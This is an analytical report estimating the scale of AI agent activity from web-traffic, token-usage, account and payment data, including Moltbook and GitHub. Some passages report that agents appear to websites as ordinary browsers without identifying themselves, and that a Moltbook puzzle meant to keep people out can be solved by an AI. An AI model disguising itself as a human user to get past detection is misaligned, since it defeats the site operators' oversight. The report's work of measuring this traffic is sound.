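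The Muse data allow a rough test. Meta said on October 21 that more than 10 million people had set up Muse and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day, Rijo reports. That is about 2.5 million daily users. If half as many used it at the start of October, and each gave it one task a day that took it to 5,000 sites, Muse would have made 6.25 billion site visits a day. DataDome saw about 3.2 million requests, or about one for every 2,000 of those visits.

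DataDome protects more than 75,000 sites, about one in 400 of the 29.9 million live business domains that TechnologyChecker counts. If Muse visited 5,000 sites per task, it would have had to visit DataDome's customers, many of them large companies, about a fifth as often as if it had picked business sites at random. Unless DataDome misses most of Muse's traffic, 5,000 is far too high for this agent. The test can't distinguish 10 sites per task from 100, however, and a research agent may read far more sites than a shopping agent does.

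### Agents that pass as people

Counts of declared agents are a lower bound on agent traffic. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a finding by Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 included no verified identity. Muse appears to websites as the Chrome browser. PPC Land describes Comet similarly, and says that Anthropic's Claude extension appears as Chrome with an extension installed, while ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. An extension is especially hard to spot because it runs in the user's own browser and on their own connection.

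If only 2.3% of agent sessions carry a verified identity, there are about 43 agent sessions for every verified one. Multiplying DataDome's or HUMAN's counts by 43 would give too high a total, because they already include agents such as Muse that don't identify themselves. The 2.3% figure also comes from logins, registrations and checkouts, and agents may behave differently elsewhere. But Arkose could count only the agents it recognized, so any that passed for people are missing from its figures too.

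Some requests falsely use the names of AI crawlers, which inflates counts based on names alone. TechnologyChecker reports that HUMAN found 5.7% of requests using the names of 16 AI crawlers were fake, including 16.7% of those using the name ChatGPT-User. This error is much smaller than the undercount from agents that don't identify themselves.

Some agents skip web pages and use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. DataDome saw peaks of nearly 500,000 MCP requests a day in the second quarter. A month at that peak rate would total about 15 million requests, roughly a quarter of what agentic browsers sent in September.

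### A range for the agents' share

No source measures agents' share of all requests directly, but three quantities multiply to give it:

agents' share = AI bots' share of all requests × recognized agents' share of AI-bot requests × actual agent requests per recognized one

| October 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bots' share of all requests | 0.35% | 2% | 10% |
| Recognized agents' share of AI-bot requests | 1.8% | 3.5% | 7% |
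| Actual agent requests per recognized one | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Agents' share of all requests | 0.006% | 0.14% | 3.5% |

The low estimate of AI bots' share of all requests is about 0.35%. Akamai found that AI bots made up nearly 1% of bot traffic in 2025, and the estimate assumes that bots make 35% of all requests. The high estimate rounds up DataDome's finding, published by Business Wire, that 9.75% of one customer's traffic came from AI agents, as DataDome broadly defines them. The middle estimate is a judgment. AI bots other than Googlebot made 4.2% of the HTML requests Cloudflare measured in 2025, according to Search Engine Land, but their share of all requests should be lower because they mostly fetch HTML.

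**Recognized agents.** The low figure is DataDome's 0.7% for September multiplied by 2.6, the growth factor HUMAN saw in agentic traffic from September to October. The high figure starts from HUMAN's 1.7% for December 2025. October's agent traffic was eight times August's, and August 2026 had set a record, so October's was at least eight times December's. Total AI traffic roughly doubled on DataDome's network between the first and third quarters. If it also doubled on HUMAN's after December, the agents' share was about 1.7% × 8 ÷ 2, or 7%. The middle figure is half the high one.

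The last multiplier, which accounts for agents that the security companies fail to recognize, is a guess. A value of 1 means that the companies recognize every request from an agent, and a value of 5 means that they miss four in five.

The low and high results require all three assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 0.02% to 1% is more reasonable. The middle estimate is one request in about 700, including agents that a person is watching. User-action fetchers make up 3.66% of AI crawling, and counting them as agents too would add only about 0.07 percentage points to that estimate.

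The blog flyingpenguin was right to doubt that agents caused the recent rise in bot traffic. Bots' share of all requests on Cloudflare's network rose by about five points between September 2025 and June 2026. Even the high estimate of 3.5% for October implies only about 0.4% in August, before agent traffic grew eightfold.

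## How many agents run unattended, estimated from usage data

A website's logs can't show whether anyone is watching the agent that visits it. The companies that run AI models have better evidence, because every step an agent takes uses tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for. The flow of tokens at one moment gives a rough count of running agents:

unattended agents running = tokens per second × agents' share × unattended share ÷ tokens per second per agent

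The estimate for late 2026 is about 200,000 unattended agents running at an average moment, compared with roughly a billion people online. It could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because two of its four inputs are largely guesswork.

### Tokens processed

Google publishes a regular series. It covers the interfaces (APIs) through which other companies' software calls Google's models. They processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and nearly 32 billion a year later. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives the quarters in between:

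| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google API tokens per minute | 7 billion | over 10 billion | 16 billion | 22 billion | nearly 32 billion |

Google processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its AI products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 74 billion a minute, more than three times the API figure for the second quarter of 2026. But this total includes consumer products such as AI answers in Google Search, so the API figure is a better starting point for counting agents.

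OpenAI told investors earlier in 2026 that its own APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute. If that volume has since doubled, as Google's did between the first and third quarters, the two companies' APIs now process about 62 billion tokens a minute. This excludes Anthropic, smaller providers and the agents that developers sell directly to users. To include them, the estimate below uses a total of 150 billion tokens a minute, or 2.5 billion a second, more than half of which is a guess.

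### The share that agents use

The best evidence on agents' share of AI output comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT for the same groups of users. As of June 11, 2026, Codex produced 16.5% of the combined output for people with personal accounts, 63.3% for organizations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives 64% for enterprise customers that month.

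Companies that build on an API probably resemble the organizations most, so 60% is a reasonable value for agents' share of tokens. However, the split between Codex and ChatGPT only roughly matches the split between agents and chat. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one outside tool. (A turn is the work a model does between one user message and the next.) Some Codex use was therefore plain conversation, and some ChatGPT use was agent work.

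A share of tokens is also a poor measure of how many people use agents. Fewer than 1% of active personal-account users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but they generated enough text with it to account for its 16.5% share.

### The share that nobody watches

To study supervision, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic used its model, Claude, to review each call in context, and Claude classified 73% of them as involving a person in some way.

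That figure is an upper limit. When Anthropic's researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when there was none. A transcript may contain a message from a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a message the agent is moderating. At least 27% of calls therefore had nobody involved, unless customers had people approving actions in parts of their systems that Anthropic couldn't see.

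The share of calls that Claude classified as having a person in the loop also fell with task complexity, from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks probably also use more tokens per action, so this estimate bases the unattended share on them and sets it at one third.

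Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, measures delegation instead. In September 2025 it classed 77% of business use of the API as automation, meaning that the customer hands over a task rather than working through it with the model. Someone who delegates a task may still watch it being done, so 77% is more like an upper limit on the unattended share than an estimate of it. Using 77% in place of one third would more than double the estimated number of unattended agents.

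Turn lengths suggest that only a low share of interactive use is unattended. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for the user to still be at the screen. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. These long turns matter despite being rare, because one 45-minute turn adds as much to the average number of agents running as 60 turns of 45 seconds.

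Anthropic's own staff also went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The time a task would take a person doesn't show how long an agent runs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users made at least one Codex request in May 2026 that would take a person more than eight hours. In December 2025 the share was 2.1%, according to Johnston and colleagues. An agent might finish such a task in half an hour, so the formula can't use these human hours as running time.

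### Tokens per agent

The rate at which one agent uses tokens is the easiest input to get badly wrong. A model doesn't remember earlier steps by itself, so the agent's software usually sends it the whole history again at every step, and the provider counts those tokens each time. Suppose an agent takes one step every 20 seconds. At each step it reads 50,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier results, and writes 500 new ones:

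(50,000 + 500) ÷ 20 ≈ 2,500 tokens per second

Only 25 of the 2,500 tokens an agent processes each second are new text. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported the tokens that Google's APIs were "processing" without separating reading from writing, and that word suggests the total includes both. Dividing such a total by an agent's writing speed of 25 tokens per second would overestimate the number of agents a hundredfold.

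The step time and the 50,000 tokens are assumptions, and real agents vary widely. An agent that checks a calendar may read 2,000 tokens per step, while one that works on a large program may read several hundred thousand.

The rate also changes as the software around a model improves. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. With the same model, better handling of its earlier reasoning and context raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to one-sixth as many.

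Growth in tokens is therefore a poor guide to growth in agents. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that an earlier Google total mainly reflected computing effort and that token consumption was growing faster than actual usage. If agents come to read twice as much at each step, the token count could nearly double with no change in the number of agents.

### The estimate

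Putting the four values together gives

2.5 billion × 0.6 × ⅓ ÷ 2,500 = 200,000 unattended agents

Applying the same assumptions to Google's published API volume alone gives about 43,000. The table shows how the main estimate changes when one input changes by a factor of three and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Central value | Agents if the input is a third as large | Agents if it is three times as large |
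|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per minute, all providers | 150 billion | 67,000 | 600,000 |
| Agents' share of tokens | 60% | 67,000 | 333,000 (share capped at 100%) |
| Unattended share | 33% | 67,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per agent | 2,500 | 600,000 | 67,000 |

If all four inputs were wrong in the same direction, the result would be as low as 2,500 or as high as 9 million. Independent errors partly cancel, which leaves a range of roughly 20,000 to 1.5 million.

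The central values for supervision are also getting old. Anthropic's data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. New users tend to supervise more closely, as the Claude Code data on automatic approval showed, but people also tend to supervise less as models improve. It isn't clear which effect has been larger.

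### People online at one moment

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that compiles internet statistics, put the number of internet users at about 6 billion in 2025. Its definition covers anyone who went online in the previous three months, so it includes people who do so rarely. With the convention of four hours a day for each user, the average number online at one moment is

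6 billion × 4 ÷ 24 = 1 billion people

If people averaged two hours a day online, 500 million would be online at any moment, and at six and a half hours, about 1.6 billion would be. The number of agents is much more uncertain.

On the central estimate of 200,000 agents, one unattended agent is running for every 5,000 people online. Even the extreme case of 9 million agents is less than 1% of the number of people online. Running around the clock, 200,000 agents do about three seconds of unattended work per internet user per day, compared with the four hours a user spends online.

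Unattended agents outnumber people online when the average internet user has more than four hours of unattended agent work running on their behalf each day. Those hours can come from one agent running for four hours or 48 agents running for five minutes each.

Some people already exceed that level if attended work counts too. Johnston and colleagues found that the median user among OpenAI employees had Codex running for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. Users at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents running nonstop. If all 6 billion internet users had matched the median employee, about 625 million agents would have been running at once. The company's mean would be higher than its median if a few heavy users pulled it up, so if everyone used agents as OpenAI's staff did, agents might already outnumber people online.

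Daily running time was substantially lower outside OpenAI than inside it, and about two thirds of outside Codex users never had two agents working at once in the week before June 11. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point that week, and they probably did not watch each one closely.

### Checking the estimate from the user side

Counting users instead of tokens gives a partial check. Codex had about 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to Growth Academy's *OpenAI Says Knowledge Workers Are Flooding Into Codex*, a marketing site that cites OpenAI's data. If half of them used it on a given day, and each had it running for an hour, then

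2.5 million × 1 ÷ 24 ≈ 104,000 agents

would have been running at once, with or without someone watching. The token method implies 600,000 such agents across all providers, so Codex would have made up about a sixth of them.

A higher figure is possible. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. If Codex's 5 million users did the same and the agent worked the whole time, about 595,000 agents would have been running at once, matching the token estimate for all agents worldwide. That is surely too high for Codex, because the 20 hours include time people spend reading results and writing instructions. Still, this suggests the token estimate is more likely too low than too high, particularly as Codex has probably gained users since June.

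User-side figures can't replace the token method because they miss many of the agents that matter most to this estimate. Johnston and colleagues excluded non-interactive turns, such as those a script starts in a batch, which people are unlikely to be watching.

We can also compare the estimate with web traffic. Agents of all kinds sent roughly 0.14% of web requests in October, according to the middle estimate from the security companies' data. If 600,000 of them were running while a billion people were online, each agent sent three to four times as many requests per minute as a person did. That seems plausible, since people send few requests while they watch a video or read a page, but both estimates are so uncertain that their agreement is only weak evidence.

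### What a token count leaves out

Many running agents never visit a website. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and a coding agent may spend its whole run editing files and testing programs on one company's machines. These agents belong in a count of all running agents, but a publisher estimating how many agents might visit its pages would need a smaller number, perhaps half of that count.

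Idle agents cause a much bigger discrepancy. An agent waiting for an email or its next scheduled start uses no tokens, so the formula doesn't count it. Tom's flat-hunting agent from the invented household exists all day but runs for only six minutes, so 240 such agents would exist for each one running. If every unattended agent were like Tom's, 200,000 running at once would imply 48 million set up and ready to run. Counts of registered agents and agent accounts can therefore be far higher than counts of running agents without contradicting them.

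Whether a paused agent counts as running is partly a matter of convention. An agent that has stopped to ask a question may wait hours for an answer, and Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Johnston and colleagues counted an agent as active through pauses of up to 30 minutes and excluded longer ones, mostly because those tend to be waits for the user. Measured running time would increase with a longer cut-off and decrease with a shorter one.

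Agents that run on private hardware are the hardest to count, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where no provider counts the tokens. Pichai said in July 2026 that people had downloaded Google's Gemma models, which are small enough to run on local devices, more than 900 million times. Many people try a model once, and one company's servers may fetch the same file repeatedly, so downloads can't be counted as agents. But if one download in a thousand led to an unattended agent that ran continuously, there would be 900,000 of them, more than four times the central estimate for all commercial providers. That would still be fewer than one agent for every thousand people online.

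## Accounts held by agents and by people

Unlike a web request, an account lasts until somebody closes it, even if nobody uses it. Accounts are usually free to open, so a single operator can hold thousands. An agent can also work without its own account, as a shopping agent does when it signs in as its user. Mass registration therefore inflates a count of agents' accounts, and the count misses agents that use people's logins.

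Platforms have the best data on who holds their accounts, but they have reasons to report few fakes, because advertisers pay to reach people and investors value a social network by how many users it has. Outside researchers lack that incentive but see only public profiles. The main figures Meta and X have disclosed are for fake or spam accounts, not agents. These categories overlap only partly, since a person can run a fake account by hand and a bot that posts weather warnings may break no rule.

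### What Meta and X disclose

Meta estimates in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, that "violating" accounts alone made up less than 5% of its daily active people in the fourth quarter of 2025. Daily active people are those who use Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp on a given day, and violating accounts are those that Meta believes exist to break its terms, including bots and spam. Reviewers examine a limited sample of accounts and judge whether each looks inauthentic. They see less on WhatsApp, where messages are encrypted.

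The word "alone" means that Meta leaves out anyone who has at least one active legitimate account. This matters for counting agents because a spammer with a thousand fake profiles and one real one adds nothing to the 5%. Meta attributes the rise from its previous estimate to a change of method. It publishes the estimate once a year, so the next is due in early 2027.

Meta (2026) told the signatories of the European Union's disinformation code that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. It acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, does not list fake accounts among the two areas where the prevalence of violations changed. Meta also counts a personal profile set up for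 a business or a pet as fake, so its fake-account figures include accounts that people run by hand.

The large removal totals can be consistent with the low percentages of fake accounts. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* reports that VAB, a trade body for video advertising whose members compete with Meta, compared that year's removals to 43% of the world's population. This compares accounts removed over a whole year with people alive at one time. If Facebook has about 2 billion daily users, 5% of them is 100 million fake accounts on a given day. Facebook removes 1.1 billion a quarter, or 12 million a day, so the two figures agree if a fake account lasts about eight days on average. Meta catches many within minutes, but others may last for months.

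When Twitter, now X, prepared to sell shares in 2013, it estimated that false or spam accounts were less than 5% of its monthly active users, according to Business Insider's *Twitter Admits 5% Of Its 'Users' Are Fake*. For late 2021 it still gave "fewer than 5%", but of the daily users who could see advertisements. Because both estimates are upper limits and use different denominators, they are weak evidence of how the share of such accounts changed.

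Twitter (2022) described the method in a letter to the securities regulator. Every quarter, Twitter drew thousands of accounts at random from its daily users, and several trained reviewers independently checked each one. The reviewers could see private data, such as how someone had registered the account. But Twitter drew the sample after removing accounts it already knew were spam, so the 5% covered only the spam accounts its automatic systems had missed. Twitter also counted a person with several accounts as several users.

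The reviewers' judgment matters more than sampling error. With 3,000 accounts and a true share of 5%, chance alone would move the result by about 0.8 percentage points either way. But if the reviewers recognized only half of the fakes and never mislabeled a real user, a finding of 5% would mean a true share of 10%. An AI agent that writes fluent, varied posts is harder to recognize than the spam of 2022, so the same procedure would probably miss more fakes today.

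X now belongs to SpaceX, whose share-sale filing uses a looser count. SpaceX reported more than 1.3 billion "supported accounts" active across X and the Grok chatbot in the year to March 2026, about 550 million of them active monthly. The filing defines a supported account as "a human, bot or similar account" that logged in, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*. This definition shows only that SpaceX doesn't subtract bots, though Techdirt reads it as an admission that bots almost certainly produce much of X's activity. A forecast of agents' share of accounts can't use this total unless SpaceX splits it by type of account.

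### Why bot detectors flag people

Outsiders have usually reported more bots than Twitter did. In questions that Twitter (2018) answered, a US senator cited researchers' estimate that up to 15% of accounts, or 48 million, were automated. Twitter maintained that the share was much lower. During Elon Musk's 2022 bid for the company, The Information wrote that most independent researchers put the share of fake, spam or automated accounts far above 5%.

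Much of this gap could come from the base rate, the true share of accounts that are bots. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people. Among 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are bots, it flags 400 bots and 950 people. About 70% of the flagged accounts are human, and a researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 13.5% of accounts are bots. Twitter's 5% and the researchers' 15% could therefore come from nearly the same population.

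| True share of bots | Share the detector flags | People among the flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 93% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 70% |
| 20% | 24% | 33% |
| 50% | 45% | 11% |

With these error rates, the detector overestimates the share of bots when they are less than a third of accounts and underestimates it when they are more. A study that relies on it would therefore tend to report too many bots for years and then report the crossover late.

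In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 Twitter accounts already known to be bots or people. Many studies had used this Indiana University tool to score accounts. Over three months, its scores separated the two groups poorly, especially in German, and drifted enough that the same account could be classified as a person one week and a bot another.

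In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found none that were. Most plainly belonged to ordinary people. This is strong evidence that those studies mostly counted false positives, but it doesn't prove that Twitter had no social bots, because manual inspection can miss a skilful one.

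### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modeled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers have had more ways to count this population than they have on most platforms.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents, early 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Human owners behind them | about 17,000 |
| Agents that had ever posted or commented by October 6 | 184,909 |
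| Agents active in the busiest week | about 124,000 |
| Agents active per week after the decline | under 12,400 |
| Agents with a clearly regular posting rhythm, first two weeks | 1,510 |

The count of owners comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the security company Wiz described an exposed database. Wiz found 88 registered agents for every owner. Moltbook didn't limit how fast someone could register agents or check that an "agent" was an AI and not a person with a script. It later added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can give it to an AI model to solve.

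Most agents registered on Moltbook never posted or commented. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments over eight months. They calculate that the agents that wrote them were about 12% of the 1.5 million registered early on. By June, Moltbook's counter had reached about 2.9 million, which would lower the share to about 6%.

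The active population peaked during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. By autumn, less than half a percent of registered agents were active in a given week. Recruitment had nearly stopped much earlier. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 unique agents by March 29, and only about 10,000 more appeared in the next six months. The remaining agents still wrote roughly 10,000 posts a day in October. Because registrations kept growing and posting stayed high, neither measure alone would have shown how few agents were active.

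How many of the active agents acted by themselves is harder to establish. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* concludes that its data can't separate autonomous agents from ones that people direct or operate. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to do it by timing. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it will disturb them. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

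coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this rule, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

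Moltbook's 44-hour outage after the security breach provided a test, because owners then had to reconnect their agents. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li takes this as validation. The result suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners, but an attentive owner may reconnect an agent quickly and then leave it alone. The other checks gave no support, since neither the content of posts nor the owners' profiles correlated with timing.

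*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that strict regularity is good evidence of automation but objects to inferring from irregular activity that a person is posting. An agent may wake off schedule because another agent mentioned it, fall silent because its owner's laptop is off, or wake on time and decide not to post.

That last possibility alone makes Li's lower threshold unreliable. If an agent posts on a random fraction *p* of its scheduled checks, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on one check in five scores 0.89, in the ambiguous range, and only agents that post on more than three quarters of their checks score below 0.5. The 15.3% is therefore probably too low an estimate of autonomous agents. Random skipping can't raise the score above 1.0, however, so the 54.8% needs another explanation, such as people or the interruptions that *Autoreflection* lists.

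Li found that four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of one another, wrote 32% of all comments in the two weeks studied. This kind of bot farming fell to 0.5% of activity after the platform intervened.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price, and the site's founders joined Meta's AI laboratory (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). The site is still running. Registered agents outnumbered their owners 88 to 1 within days of the launch, but in the busiest week the ratio of active agents to the owners Wiz had found was closer to 7 to 1.

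### Accounts inside organizations

A machine identity is any credential that a company gives to software so that it can reach other software. Examples include the certificate that proves a web server is genuine, the key a billing program uses to query a database and the account a nightly backup runs under. CyberArk, which sells tools for managing these credentials, reported 82 machine identities per employee in its *2025 Identity Security Landscape*, a survey of security managers.

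The 82 identities per employee include ordinary programs as well as agents. CyberArk's equivalent report gave a ratio of 45 to 1 in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so nearly all of those identities must have belonged to ordinary programs. The ratio has risen since, partly because companies now split applications into many small services that each need credentials.

Agents add to the total, but not one for one. An assistant that reads email, books rooms and files expenses may need three keys, while another needs none because it works through an employee's own login. A company that wants to know how many agents it has would do better to list the tasks it has delegated and the person responsible for each.

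### Agents on GitHub

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, offers better evidence because much of its activity is public. People propose changes to a project's code by submitting pull requests, which the project's maintainers can discuss, accept or reject. Coding agents submit them too, and many leave a recognizable mark, such as a standard prefix in the name of the branch containing the change.

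Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan (2026) used these marks to compile *AIDev*, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests made by five coding agents, mostly in mid-2025. OpenAI's Codex made 87% of the requests. The requests involved 72,189 developers, an average of about 13 requests per developer.

Codex normally submits work through the developer's own GitHub account, so it adds no accounts. Devin, Cognition's agent, uses a single bot account, which submitted 29,744 of the pull requests in the dataset on behalf of many customers. A count of GitHub accounts would reflect almost none of this work. The marks that identify agents' work are also incomplete, because a developer can remove them or paste an agent's code into an ordinary submission.

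Agents were still a small part of GitHub in 2025. Developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month that year, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* report, so the agents' pull requests in the dataset made up roughly 1% of the total over the months when Codex was active. That share is surely higher now, because Codex gained users quickly in 2026. A pull request is also weak evidence that an agent was working unattended, since a person often reads the code before accepting it.

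### Forecasts of agent numbers

The forecast that companies cite most often, 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028, comes from a 2025 publication by the research firm IDC that Microsoft sponsored. Microsoft sells software for building and managing agents, and it has repeated the number in its marketing without giving a definition or method that would let others check it. The total could refer to agents that someone has set up, agents in regular use or agents running at once, and Moltbook shows how widely those counts can differ.

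If the forecast is right and refers to agents that someone has set up, there would still be more than four internet users for every agent. If each agent ran for six minutes a day, as Tom's does, about 5.4 million would be running at an average moment, compared with roughly a billion people online. To outnumber those people, the 1.3 billion agents would each have to run more than 18 hours a day.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that there would eventually be more AI agents than people. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that year that he hoped his company would one day have 50,000 employees and 100 million AI assistants, or 2,000 per employee. Both men's companies profit if others believe them, though that doesn't make them wrong. A bigger problem is that neither man gave a date or defined what counts as one agent. If every registered agent counts, one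 person could fulfil Zuckerberg's prediction by running a script that registers enough of them.

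## Payments and purchases made by agents

A count of card purchases is harder to inflate than a count of accounts, because each purchase moves money, while opening a thousand accounts can cost nothing. Agents make a tiny share of card purchases. On blockchains, programs already pay one another hundreds of thousands of times a day, but a count of these payments isn't harder to inflate, because much of the money goes back to whoever sent it.

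### Four stages of delegation

Suppose Ana wants a pair of headphones. She can hand over more or less of the purchase:

1. The agent recommends a pair, and Ana buys it on the shop's site.
2. The agent puts the headphones in a basket, and Ana checks out.
3. The agent prepares the whole order and pays once Ana confirms.
4. Ana sets a limit beforehand, such as $100 for headphones this week, and the agent pays without asking again.

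Only the fourth stage is unattended. It matches AP2's "Human Not Present" mode.

Most consumer products stay at the first stage. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), an investor's report, concludes that agents mainly recommend products and can seldom complete a purchase by themselves. OpenAI added a checkout to its chatbot in September 2025 but shut it down within six months, citing a lack of flexibility, and went back to sending shoppers to retailers' sites. Perplexity's Instant Buy was still available in June 2026, but only to US customers and only with merchants that use PayPal's checkout.

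The technical standards have developed faster than the products. Four major standards appeared within about a year, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). The descriptions below follow *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

| Standard | Backers | What it does | Furthest stage |
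|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Lets a user complete a purchase within a chat | 3 |
| AP2 | Google | Verifies that the user authorized the agent's purchase | 4 |
| MPP | Stripe and Tempo | Lets programs pay for services such as data or model use | 4 |
| x402 | Coinbase | Makes payment part of a web request | 4 |

At the fourth stage, a spending limit replaces the person's approval. Dune, a blockchain data company, describes MPP "sessions", in which an agent authorizes a maximum amount at the start and then makes small payments as it goes. Amazon Web Services has added budget and time limits to its agent payment system, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

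The card networks are also building payment services for agents. Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa has nearly 50 AI partners live and expects to double that number within months. Visa expects payments between businesses, especially automatic payment of invoices, to be among the first uses to catch on. Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) promotes a service called Agent Pay for Machines.

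One obstacle is that agents often choose badly. Visa (2026) tested 22 models from 12 labs on 15 shopping challenges, such as buying a TV or a laptop. Each model had to find out what the customer needed through conversation and decline to buy if nothing fit. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%, so a household that let the best model make ten such purchases unsupervised should expect about two mistakes. The test uses vague requests, and reordering the same printer ink should probably go much better. Repeat purchases are also a natural way for shoppers to start trusting agents. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, says shoppers have to gain confidence through use before they let agents pay, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026).

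### What AI assistants sell

The largest body of retail data comes from Adobe, whose analytics software covers more than a trillion visits to US retail sites. On Cyber Monday 2026, visits from AI services were up 91% from the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). These visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase and brought in 103% more revenue each, which implies that the average order was about 18% larger (2.03 ÷ 1.72).

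Adobe counts a visit when a consumer clicks on a link, so these visits are made by people at the first stage of delegation, not by agents. Growth has also slowed sharply. AI visits rose 1,373% over two years and 91% in the second year, which implies a rise of about 670% in the first.

Adobe doesn't report AI's share of all visits or sales. But if each AI visit brings in 2.03 times as much revenue as other visits, AI visits would account for half of sales once they made up a third of visits (1 ÷ 3.03). This revenue advantage might shrink before then if today's AI shoppers are unusually ready to buy. So far it has grown, from 35% on Cyber Monday 2025 to 83% in September 2026 and then to 103%. The 83% figure comes from Sugue (2026), *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*.

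Other sources do give shares, but they define AI's part in a sale very differently:

| AI's part in the sale | Where and when | Share of online sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI or agents "influenced" it | United States, Black Friday 2025 | 17% by value |
| It was "agent-mediated" | Worldwide, cited in July 2026 | 0.4% by count, 0.2% by value |
| An agent placed the order | Black Friday 2026 | 0.016% by count |

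The 17% is $3 billion out of $18 billion, according to Salesforce figures reported by The Express Tribune. The second row is from Hobart-Williams, based on research that Mastercard cited. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports the figure in the last row, one order in 6,150. The first share is about a thousand times the last. A one-year difference in dates can't explain that gap, particularly since AI use grew over the year.

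The two ends of the table fit what shoppers say they want. In September, 69% of US consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping, most commonly to find deals, compare prices and summarize promotions, according to EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026).

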